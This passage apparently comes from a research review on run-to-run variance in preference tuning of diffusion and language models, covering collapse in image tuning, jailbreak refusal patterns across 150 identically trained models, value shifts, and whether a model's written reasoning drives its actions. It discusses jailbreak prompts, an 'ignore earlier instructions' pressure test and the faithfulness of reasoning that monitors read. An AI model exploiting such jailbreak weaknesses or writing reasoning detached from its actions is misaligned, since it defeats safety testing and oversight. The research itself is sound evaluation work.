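Supervised fine-tuning, which has no loser term, did about as well as the safeguarded method. This may be because Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 for this model. With that setting, if $g^w$ and $g^l$ have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is only 0.06, so the model learns almost entirely from the winners. Giving the loser a constant lower weight achieved about two thirds of the gain.

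Results for SDXL, a larger model with a $\mu$ of 0.6, show that the losers can be useful. Supervised fine-tuning made SDXL worse on all five automatic scores, while safeguarded Diffusion-DPO improved four of the five over plain Diffusion-DPO. The improvements were small, with ImageReward rising from 1.016 to 1.033.

The safeguard's benefit also depends on the method it modifies. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding it to Diffusion-DPO won 68% of comparisons with the plain method, averaged over the five scores, but adding it to DSPO won only 52%. The published win rates are multiples of an eighth of a percentage point, which suggests 800 prompts and a standard error of about 1.8 points. The DSPO result is therefore compatible with no benefit.

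### Uneven credit across denoising steps

In policy-gradient training, all denoising steps receive the same advantage but do not have the same influence on the update. Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, trace the difference to the sampler. PPO and GRPO compare each step's probability under the updated and old policies. The logarithm of that ratio is

$$\log\rho_t=-\left[w(t)\,(\hat\epsilon_\theta-\hat\epsilon_{\text{old}})\cdot\epsilon_t+\tfrac12\|w(t)\,(\hat\epsilon_\theta-\hat\epsilon_{\text{old}})\|^2\right]$$

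where $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ and $\hat\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' noise predictions and $\epsilon_t$ is the fresh noise that the sampler added. The weight $w(t)$ comes from the noise schedule and has nothing to do with how much the step contributed to the reward. In DDIM, a common sampler, it varies by orders of magnitude between steps.

The same change in the network's prediction therefore moves the ratio much further at some steps than at others. Steps with a large weight dominate the gradient until their ratios leave the clipping range, after which those steps may contribute nothing. In these experiments, the range extends only 0.0001 on either side of 1.

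PCPO evens out the credit in diffusion models by adjusting the noise added at each step until $w(t)$ is constant. The same adjustment would distort a flow model's sampler too much, so for flow models PCPO instead makes the weights in the loss proportional to the length of each step. A step four times as long then gets four times the credit. Under DanceGRPO, it would get only about twice the credit, because the weight grows roughly with the square root of the length.

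PCPO also uses $\log\rho_t$ directly instead of $\rho_t-1$, which avoids a rounding problem. Before the first update on a batch, the ratio $\rho_t$ should be exactly 1, but Lee and Ye typically measured averages of 0.99997 to 0.99998. The clipping range is so narrow that this error uses up 20% to 30% of the distance to the limit.

The table shows how many epochs (rounds of generating images and updating the model) each method needed to reach a target reward.

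| Model and method | Reward | Target | Epochs without PCPO | Epochs with PCPO | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO, smaller batch | Aesthetic score | 6.90 | 260 | 131 | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO, larger batch | Aesthetic score | 6.90 | 147 | 118 | 25% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO, smaller batch | BERTScore | 0.52 | 246 | 198 | 24% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO, larger batch | BERTScore | 0.52 | 191 | 146 | 31% |
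| Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO | HPS v2.1 | 0.37 | 236 | 188 | 26% |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | HPS v2.1 | 0.36 | 209 | 148 | 41% |

PCPO's speed-up over the baseline depends heavily on the target. With the smaller batch, PCPO took 112 epochs to reach a BERTScore of 0.49, while the baseline took 90. BERTScore here measures how well another model's description of the image matches the prompt. Across all the targets Lee and Ye report, the speed-up ranges from −20% to 136%, and they warn that random prompts and seeds make these figures noisy.

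A further experiment by Lee and Ye supports their explanation. DanceGRPO already gives short, high-noise steps more credit than their length justifies. When they gave those steps even more credit, the reward rose slightly faster at first but ended below the baseline. Shifting credit the other way would have been an equally large change, so matching credit to step length seems to matter, not just the size of the change.

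The evidence on collapse is stronger for image quality than for diversity. Lee and Ye compared the tuned models' images with the original model's using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a recognition network. At similar or higher rewards, images from models tuned with PCPO stayed closer to the original model's. The FID was 40.4 with PCPO and 46.2 without it for FLUX, and 22.1 with PCPO and 24.1 without it for DDPO with the aesthetic reward and the larger batch. Diversity, measured by the average LPIPS distance between images, rose from 0.632 to 0.653 in the DDPO experiment but fell slightly in both DanceGRPO experiments.

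Lee and Ye also treat a lower Inception Score as evidence against collapse, although people usually read a higher score as better. They do so because a larger batch, which should protect diversity, also lowered the score. This interpretation is plausible for a task with only 45 simple prompts, but it makes the score weak evidence for a general claim.

### One style for every prompt

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes diversity collapse in FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. After DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO training on the HPS v2.1 reward, the model drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. It also produced the same bright, glossy look when prompts asked for dim lighting or black and white. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse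 and blame the reward model, which scores overly smooth, glossy images higher than people would.

Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four kinds of diversity.

- **Identity.** A face-recognition network compares the generated portraits. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, so lower is better.
- **Style.** For each generated image, the benchmark finds the most similar picture in a large set of real paintings, then estimates what share of the set an unlimited number of images would match. The score divides this share by the share for a separate set of real paintings.
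- **Layout.** The score is 1 minus the average overlap between object positions in different images of the same prompt.
- **Tone.** The score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

| FLUX.1-dev | HPS v2.1 reward | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
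| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward and lost the most diversity, including three quarters of its style score. Most DivGenBench prompts name the feature that should vary, so the benchmark partly measures whether a model still follows instructions. Instruction-following did get worse on GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain the requested objects and attributes, where the score fell from 0.66 to 0.52 with both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO.

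Chen and colleagues' own method, D2-Align, corrects the reward before tuning the generator. HPS v2.1 turns the image and the prompt into vectors, called embeddings, and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector $b$, add it to the prompt's embedding $e$ or subtract it, and rescale each result to length 1, giving $e_+$ and $e_-$. The corrected embedding is

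$$\tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-)$$

With the paper's setting of $\omega=1.5$ and a small $b$, this is roughly $e+2b$. The vector trains for 3,000 steps with the generator frozen, and then the generator trains for 20 steps on the corrected reward with the vector frozen.

The first stage adjusts $b$ to raise the scores of the untuned generator's own images. This presumably reduces the advantage of glossy images over ordinary ones, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, so the case for the correction depends on its results.

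Those results are good but hard to attribute to the correction alone. D2-Align was more diverse than the untuned model on all four measures, but it trained for only 20 steps, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO models for 300. SRPO, which also trained for 20 steps, beat the untuned model on three of the four measures. D2-Align also reached a lower reward than DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO, so the models hadn't optimised the reward equally far. Chen and colleagues' comparison of D2-Align with and without the learned vector is a fairer test, and the vector improved every measure they plotted.

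Human evaluation gave similar results. Twenty evaluators compared the five models on 100 prompts and chose D2-Align's image as the best overall 48% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. For variety of tone, they preferred D2-Align 34% of the time and the untuned model 27%, but DanceGRPO only 10% and Flow-GRPO 8%.

Adding a second reward also reduced the collapse. When Chen and colleagues combined HPS v2.1 with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its prompt, Flow-GRPO's style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316. Both remained below the untuned model's.

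### Same reward, different diversity

Kang and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds, and their results show how much one recipe can vary in whether it collapses. Their method, SQDF, adjusts each denoising step using the gradient of the reward and includes a KL penalty. Like PCPO, it changes how much credit each step gets, but in SQDF the credit shrinks exponentially towards the early, noisy steps. Without this discount, the final aesthetic score was higher, but prompt alignment and diversity dropped sharply.

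One experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the aesthetic score, with a limited number of scorer queries for each method. SEIKO, an earlier method, also has a KL penalty but sends the reward gradient back through the whole denoising process. SEIKO and SQDF each have two versions that encourage exploration differently. The table gives means and SDs over the three seeds.

| Measure | PPO with KL penalty | SEIKO-Bootstrap | SEIKO-UCB | SQDF-Bootstrap | SQDF-UCB |
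|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (the target) | 6.63 ± 0.45 | 7.80 ± 0.11 | 7.49 ± 0.18 | 7.87 ± 0.11 | 7.87 ± 0.15 |
| ImageReward | −1.35 ± 1.30 | −1.69 ± 0.64 | −1.08 ± 0.96 | 1.14 ± 0.08 | 1.10 ± 0.12 |
| LPIPS diversity | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.12 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
| DreamSim diversity | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.04 |

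Most of the variation between runs does not show up in the target score. SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF-Bootstrap have the same SD on the aesthetic score, but SEIKO's SD on ImageReward is eight times SQDF's. The ratio is also eight for the UCB versions. Both ratios exceed the 6.2 needed for significance with three runs per method, so SQDF probably gives more repeatable results on ImageReward.

SEIKO-UCB's DreamSim scores across three runs have a mean of 0.32 and an SD of 0.24, so the lowest must be below 0.2 and the highest above 0.45. One run therefore lost most of its diversity, while another came fairly close to SQDF's average of 0.54. The aesthetic scores of these two runs can't have differed by more than about 0.4, so a developer who trained once and watched only the reward would not have known whether the model had lost most of its diversity.

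### Stable curves and repeatable runs

The other studies offer less evidence about repeatability. Fu and colleagues plot each training curve as a single line with no spread over seeds, and Chen and colleagues list one seed, 42. In these papers, "stable" training means that errors, rewards or image quality behaved well within a run. A method could give a smooth curve every time and still produce models that differ considerably in diversity.

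Lee and Ye calculate their p-values, such as 0.001 for PCPO's lower FID on FLUX, from separate scores for each prompt, so the p-values don't account for differences between training runs. Their human study, in which 629 responses favoured a PCPO model over two DanceGRPO checkpoints, doesn't account for these differences either. Lee and Ye say the cost of DanceGRPO limited how often they could repeat its training.

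Agreement across different settings can partly make up for the missing repeats. PCPO was faster in all six comparisons in the table of training speeds. If it made no difference, all six would favor the same side only about 3% of the time. Fu and colleagues' safeguard likewise raised the HPS v2 score in all six combinations of two generators and three tuning methods, although some of their baselines were published checkpoints they hadn't trained themselves. Both methods therefore probably help on average. Neither set of comparisons shows how much runs vary within any one setting, or how often a run with the method still collapses.

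## Does safety behaviour repeat from one run to the next?

When a developer repeats only the tuning of a small language model, the new model refuses nearly the same prompts as the old one. The two differ noticeably more if the developer also repeats the pretraining. The main evidence is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which compares 150 one-billion-parameter models prompt by prompt.

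The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. The researchers used 25 pretraining datasets, which differ in their sources and filtering, and three base models per dataset, each with its own pretraining seed. They post-trained every base model twice, using the same procedure with two different seeds. The procedure was supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, some showing refusals of harmful requests, followed by DPO on about 378,000 preference pairs.

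Each model wrote 20 answers at temperature 1 to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. A judge model called WildGuard then marked each answer as a refusal or not. A model's compliance rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that are not refusals, including answers that contain nothing harmful.

For each pair of models, the researchers correlated compliance rates across the prompts. The correlation shows whether the two models fail on the same prompts, but not whether they fail equally often. If one model complied 10 points more often than the other on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1. The average rates therefore need a separate comparison.

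| What the two models share | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 0.982–0.985 |
| Pretraining dataset, but not the base model | 0.811 | 0.804–0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766–0.788 |

This order held for all 25 datasets.

### Removing the sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a compliance rate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate at 1. The noise in one model's rates is independent of the noise in the other's. It leaves their covariance unchanged on average but increases each model's variance, which makes the measured correlation too low. If $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the shares of each model's measured variance that are not noise, called the reliabilities, then

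$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

To estimate a model's reliability, the researchers split its 20 answers to each prompt into two halves of ten and correlated the halves' compliance rates across prompts. This correlation, $r_{10}$, is the reliability of a rate based on ten answers. For 20 answers, the reliability is $2r_{10}/(1+r_{10})$.

The first twelve models tested had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.953. Pairs with the same base model had an average measured correlation of 0.930. Dividing by a typical reliability of 0.945 to correct for sampling noise raises this to 0.984. The same correction raises the correlation for pairs from different pretraining runs from 0.767 to 0.81. Without it, changing the post-training seed would appear to lower the correlation by 0.07, but most of that drop is sampling noise.

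The researchers later post-trained these twelve models again with the same seeds, changing only how the GPUs divided the work during supervised fine-tuning. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999, so the correction works as it should.

### Which prompts fail and how often

The correlations also show roughly where the pattern of failures comes from. Suppose each model's compliance rates are the sum of independent parts from the prompts, the pretraining dataset, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. If the rates vary equally in all models, the correlation between two models is the share of the variance they have in common. The steps between 0.779, 0.811, 0.984 and 1 then give the contribution of each part. The researchers analysed the average compliance rate separately, after correcting it for the judge's errors.

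| Source | Share of the variance in which prompts fail | Share of the variance in how often models fail | 95% interval for how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the same for all models | 78% | – | – |
| Pretraining dataset | 3% | 49% | 12–70% |
| Base model (pretraining run) | 17% | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 2% | 19% | 11–37% |

The pattern of refusals across prompts is mostly the same in all 150 models, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others. The pretraining run accounts for nearly four fifths of the remaining variation. The pretraining dataset appears to have the largest effect on the average refusal rate, although the intervals are wide, and the post-training seed accounts for about a fifth of the variance in that rate. Repeating the tuning therefore leaves the order of the prompts almost unchanged but can still change how often a model refuses overall.

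A subset of 1,212 prompts combines 300 harmful requests with 91 standard templates. On this subset, the correlation between two models was 0.210 higher when they shared a base model than when they came from different pretraining runs. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the gap grew to 0.525. Models from the same pretraining run thus share weaknesses to particular combinations of template and request, beyond the templates and requests that are difficult for every model.

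### Reusing test prompts on another run

The prompts that one model handles worst are also a good test for other models. The researchers selected the tenth of the prompts on which a model complied most often, using half of its answers to select the prompts and the other half to score it. On these prompts, a second model complied 99% as often as the first if both had the same base model, 93% as often if their base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same dataset, and 92% as often if the datasets also differed.

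Template rankings carry over less well. The template with the highest compliance rate on one model also ranked first on the other in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Each template has only 5 to 24 prompts, so templates with similar rates can change places by chance. But even when one template was 10 to 20 points ahead of another on one model, the order reversed 2% of the time on a model with the same base and 25% of the time on a model from another pretraining run.

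The differences between pretraining runs are consistent enough to identify the base model a post-trained model came from. The researchers took one post-trained model from each of the 75 base models and found the model that correlated most closely with it among those with the other post-training seed. The match had the right base model all 75 times, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. A similar test for the pretraining dataset succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases.

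A developer who reruns only the tuning can therefore reuse most earlier findings about weak points. After a new pretraining run, old test prompts are still useful, but the developer also needs to search for new weaknesses.

### The same pretraining seed twice

Reusing the pretraining seed does little to make a run repeat. The researchers pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, data and initial weights. In a test of how such runs separate, the weights differed by a few millionths of their size after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. At the end of training, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original model as a model with a different seed would be.

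After post-training, models built on these three base models had a mean correlation of 0.844 with each other, compared with 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds on the same dataset and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Two further base models combined the initial weights of one run with the data order of another. Pairs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

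The small advantage of a shared seed is uncertain. The study's narrow intervals account only for variation from the choice of prompts. In the experiment on initial weights and data order, however, leaving out one base model at a time gave standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 for the differences. On harmless prompts, models with a shared pretraining seed correlated less closely (0.82) than models with different seeds (0.85).

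Hardware noise during pretraining changes which prompts a model refuses, but noise during post-training has almost no effect, as the correlation of 0.9999 shows. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialised ones.

### Could the judge have produced the result?

WildGuard mislabels many refusals as compliance. Two of the study's authors labelled 383 answers from the 150 models and classed 30% as compliance, while WildGuard classed 55% as compliance. WildGuard identified 98% of the answers the authors classed as compliance, but the authors agreed with only 53% of its compliance labels.

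These errors could inflate the correlations, because two models with the same base model often write nearly identical answers and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check this, the two authors labelled another 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written them or how WildGuard had marked them. The answers came from four models built on two base models, and each of the four had answered 100 prompts three times.

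The authors' labels gave a measured correlation of 0.635 for models with the same base and 0.479 for models from different pretraining runs, a gap of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a gap of 0.203. The authors settled their many disagreements by discussion, but each author's labels from before the discussion also gave a positive gap, of 0.144 and 0.124.

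The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The data are consistent with WildGuard inflating it by up to 0.157, as much as the whole gap in the authors' labels. The check also covers only two base models.

### Limits of size and training

On one dataset, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models. The gap between pairs with the same base model and pairs with different ones was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The gap therefore isn't limited to one model size, but we can't tell from three small sizes whether it would persist at tens of billions of parameters. Testing that directly would take a lot of compute. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, earlier researchers used about 15,000 GPU-hours to pretrain each of ten 7-billion-parameter models.

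The models also have weak safeguards. The first twelve refused only 70% to 78% of plainly worded harmful requests. A commercial chatbot that refuses nearly all such requests might have a different pattern of failures, and measuring them would take many more prompts because they would be rare.

Preference tuning plays only a limited part in the safety training. The refusal examples are in the supervised fine-tuning data, and no source of DPO pairs is labelled as safety data, although 14,534 pairs reuse a safety prompt. When the researchers replaced the refusal examples with other public safety data, the gap went from 0.175 to 0.178. They left out the reinforcement learning stages that normally follow in this pipeline. Online training could make post-training seeds matter more, because each run would then learn from different text.

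### How many models a comparison of refusal rates needs

Suppose a researcher wants the average compliance rate for one pretraining dataset and trains $B$ base models with $P$ post-training seeds each. The standard error follows the same kind of formula as for training runs and repeated tests:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{base}}}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{post}}}{BP}$$

With one model, the standard error is 3.44 points on WildGuard's scale, so the variances due to the base model and the post-training seed add up to $3.44^2$, or 11.8. Before correction for the judge's errors, the base model accounts for 31% of the variance in the average rate and the post-training seed for 18%. Dividing 11.8 in the ratio 31:18 gives $\sigma^2_{\text{base}}=7.5$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{post}}=4.3$, or SDs of about 2.7 and 2.1 points.

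| Base models | Post-training seeds per base model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | Very many | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Very many | 1.6 |

Three models from three pretraining runs give a better estimate than any number of models from one run. The split between the two variances is uncertain, so the values that depend on it are approximate. The values 3.44 and 1.99 don't depend on it.

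An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the real differences between the datasets, whose averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked them in the opposite order to the six-model averages 23% of the time.

Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 GPU-hours, and post-training it took about 30. Given those figures and these variances, about four post-training seeds per base model would give the smallest error for a given number of GPU-hours.

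A developer who keeps the same base model faces only the variation from post-training, which has an SD of about 2.1 points. Very little of this is sampling noise, since an average over 64,000 answers has a sampling error of at most 0.2 points.

### The DPO seed on its own

The post-training seed in the 150-model comparison controls both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In a preliminary check, the researchers varied only the DPO seed, running DPO with three seeds on one fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They also repeated the post-training with the first pair of seeds. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

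| Prompts | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | SD (points) | Change when repeating the first seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 91.2 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.6 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| HarmBench, without jailbreaks | 64.6 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| HarmBench, with jailbreaks | 55.6 | 49.9 | 50.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 52.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
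| XSTest | 40.5 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 37.3 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

Changing the DPO seed had a larger effect than hardware noise on every set of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues' benchmark scores, by contrast, varied no more across DPO seeds than across reruns of a single seed.

The model with the first seed refused most often on all seven sets, including OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are harmless but easily mistaken for harmful ones. If refusal rates on the seven sets varied independently, the same seed would rank first on all of them only about once in 700 times. The DPO seed seems to shift the model's general readiness to refuse, so a higher refusal rate from one seed doesn't necessarily mean the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests any better.

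Ai2 used the first seed for its released model, so that model may refuse somewhat more than a typical rerun would. With only three seeds, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

### Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tests this with Llama models of 1 billion parameters and Mistral models of 7 billion. The training data were about 14,600 everyday instructions with answers, rather than preference data. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers trained with five seeds, then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled.

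The widest spread, from 0.73 to 0.82, amounts to about 40 requests and includes sampling noise. With 440 prompts, chance variation on individual prompts can produce an SD of up to 2.0 points at these scores. With that SD, five equally harmful models would span 4.6 points on average, and at least 9 points about 1% of the time. But this spread was the widest of at least 20 sets of five scores. If the sets were independent, chance alone could produce a gap this wide in at least one of them about a fifth of the time, so the spread is only weak evidence that the seed changed the overall level of harm.

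The direction of the effect was much more dependable. Fine-tuning on these instructions substantially raised harmfulness for both models and both datasets. The effect of temperature was less dependable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped, so a researcher who used only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

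### Values and biases

Political values also vary between runs, but much less than they vary with the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans mostly answer differently. They varied the share of training answers that matched the Democratic majority from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The agreement score is the number of the model's answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either party's majority.

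The study ran each of five sequences of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and GRPO with three seeds. The seeds changed the data order, the initial adapter weights and the answers sampled in GRPO. The table gives the typical standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points, averaged over the eleven mixtures of training answers.

| Training sequence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
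| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Models that had only DPO after fine-tuning varied less than models that had only GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that sampling answers during training makes GRPO more variable, which fits the earlier argument about online methods. The difference was negligible for Llama, but GRPO models varied 2.8 times as much as DPO models for Qwen and 5.3 times as much for OLMo. If the eleven mixtures were independent, a ratio of about 1.5 would be significant. They aren't fully independent, because for each seed all eleven GRPO or DPO runs start from the same fine-tuned model. If each sequence gave only three independent observations, the ratio would have to exceed 6.2 to be significant, and neither Qwen nor OLMo reaches that.

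Chance variation on individual questions could explain many of the smaller SDs. There are 200 questions on political party, and the training data covered only some of them. If the measured set contains 100 of the 200, this variation could produce an SD of up to 5 points for a model whose answers are evenly divided.

The training data had a far larger effect than the seed. In one set of fine-tuned Llama models, the agreement score rose from 0.00 to 0.99 as the training answers changed from Republican to Democratic. With all three seeds, the models exaggerated the majority view in their training data. A developer could therefore predict the direction of a model's political leaning from the data, but not its exact strength.

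Models with similar agreement scores can also differ in how firmly they hold to their answers. Liu and colleagues told their Llama models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Models that started with a clear preference and kept it through later training switched on 7% of questions, while models that started out neutral switched on 33%. These models had different training data, so the gap isn't run-to-run variance, but two runs with the same score might also respond differently to pressure.

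*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites earlier work which found that cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. In this respect, they resemble refusals. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, the random seed used for instruction tuning still affected a few of the bias measures.

### Whether actions depend on the stated reasoning

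Developers may want to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. That works only if the reasoning influences the action. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied whether it does in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They trained the model using GRPO with a reward for correct decisions, rather than preference tuning.

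To measure how much the reasoning influenced decisions, they counted how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. If the content matters, keeping half of the reasoning should change fewer decisions than replacing it with filler. For the model before GRPO, the filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the half-length reasoning changed 27.7%, a difference of 12.6 percentage points.

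Three GRPO runs with different seeds gave differences of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. All three were statistically significant in tests across individual decisions, even though one had the opposite sign. The results of such tests apply only to the trained model being tested and can't be generalised to the training method.

The SD of the three values is 9.1 points. Judging by the p-values, each value has a measurement error of about 2 points, and subtracting this error barely changes the SD. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the SD is about 5 to 57 points, but even the lower end is well above the measurement error.

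Mendi and Bent also tried a reward that gave extra credit when the decision depended on the reasoning. Those three runs gave +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points. A researcher who trained one model with each reward could have found that the extra credit did 18 points better or almost 5 points worse. On average it did about 6 points better, with a standard error of 5. Results also seem to vary less with the extra credit, with an SD of 2.4 points. The other reward's SD is 3.8 times as large, but with three runs each the ratio would need to be 6.2 to be significant.

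### Does behaviour vary more than benchmark scores?

The DataDecide models allow the closest comparison because the researchers also tested the base models on ten ordinary benchmarks. Their average score had an SD of 0.58 points across pretraining seeds. The base model's contribution to the compliance rate had an SD of 2.7 points, nearly five times as large.

Much of this difference depends on how the scores are measured and averaged. WildGuard labels about twice as many answers compliant as people do, and correcting for this lowers the average compliance rate from 53% to 28%. The correction shrinks the SD in roughly the same proportion, to about 1.4 points. An average of ten benchmarks is also steadier than a single benchmark, because some of the variation cancels out. Assuming the ten scores vary equally, each would have an SD of about 1.8 points if they were independent and 0.58 points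 if they always rose and fell together. The corrected 1.4 points is within that range.

The average refusal rate varies more across pretraining runs than the average score across many benchmarks, but perhaps no more than the score on a typical single benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the benchmarks before post-training and measured refusals after it.

Reruns of the tuning alone are harder to compare across studies. Varying the post-training seed gave an SD of 2.1 points in the compliance rate, or about 1.1 after the same correction. Melikidze and colleagues' DPO models had SDs of 0.1 to 0.6 points on individual benchmarks, but they were eight times as large and trained on different data. Li's DPO models, at 1.5 billion parameters, had an SD of 0.75 points on school mathematics when the seed worked properly. Refusals may vary somewhat more than these scores,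 but the studies differ too much to be sure.

Run-to-run variation most clearly exceeds measurement noise for the dependence of actions on reasoning. But this measure is a difference between two rates and could range from −100 to +100 points, so its SD of 9.1 isn't directly comparable with the SD of a benchmark score. This SD also comes from three runs on one task.

Refusal rates may vary more between runs than benchmark scores do because many refusals depend on a common threshold. When a new seed makes a model slightly more willing to answer, it tends to refuse less across many prompts, whereas gains and losses on unrelated benchmark questions tend to cancel out. The refusal rates under the three DPO seeds fit this explanation. Developers comparing refusals between runs therefore need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

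## What can variance between runs show about an alignment procedure?

When developers call an alignment procedure reliable, they may mean that it works on average, that even its worst runs are acceptable, or that the checkpoint they plan to release is acceptable. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose 19 of a procedure's 20 runs produce models that refuse 95% of harmful requests, and the other run produces a model that refuses 40%. The average is about 92%, which is higher than that of a procedure whose models all refuse 88%. But one of the 20 runs produced a dangerous model, and the safety of a checkpoint depends on which run it came from.

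To show that a procedure works on average, a developer needs several runs and error bars that include the spread between them. To support a claim about the worst runs, the developer needs many more runs and a definition of failure chosen in advance. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, for example, takes 59 runs without a failure. To support a claim about one checkpoint, the developer doesn't strictly need a second run, but does need to test that checkpoint thoroughly in situations like those in which people will use it.

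*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes that jailbreak studies usually test one checkpoint but attribute its weak points to its data and safety training. These studies therefore use evidence about one model to support a claim about the training recipe.

### Is it enough to test the released checkpoint?

The case for ignoring variance is that the public uses only the released model. If a developer tests each candidate and discards the bad ones, the discarded models harm no users, and variance only makes training more expensive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process of this kind, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

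This argument would be conclusive if the tests caught every fault. If they miss some, the share of bad runs affects how far anyone can trust a pass. Let $p$ be the share of runs with a serious fault and $c$ the share of faulty models that the tests catch, and suppose sound models always pass. Then

$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c)+(1-p)}$$

| Share of runs with the fault | Faulty share of passing models, if tests catch 90% | Faulty share of passing models, if tests catch 50% |
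|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% |

The same test result is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the recipe rarely goes wrong. A developer who needed five runs of the same recipe to get a pass should trust that pass less than one who passed on the first run, because the failures suggest that $p$ is high. This reasoning may not apply if the developer changed the recipe after each failure, since a change may have fixed the fault.

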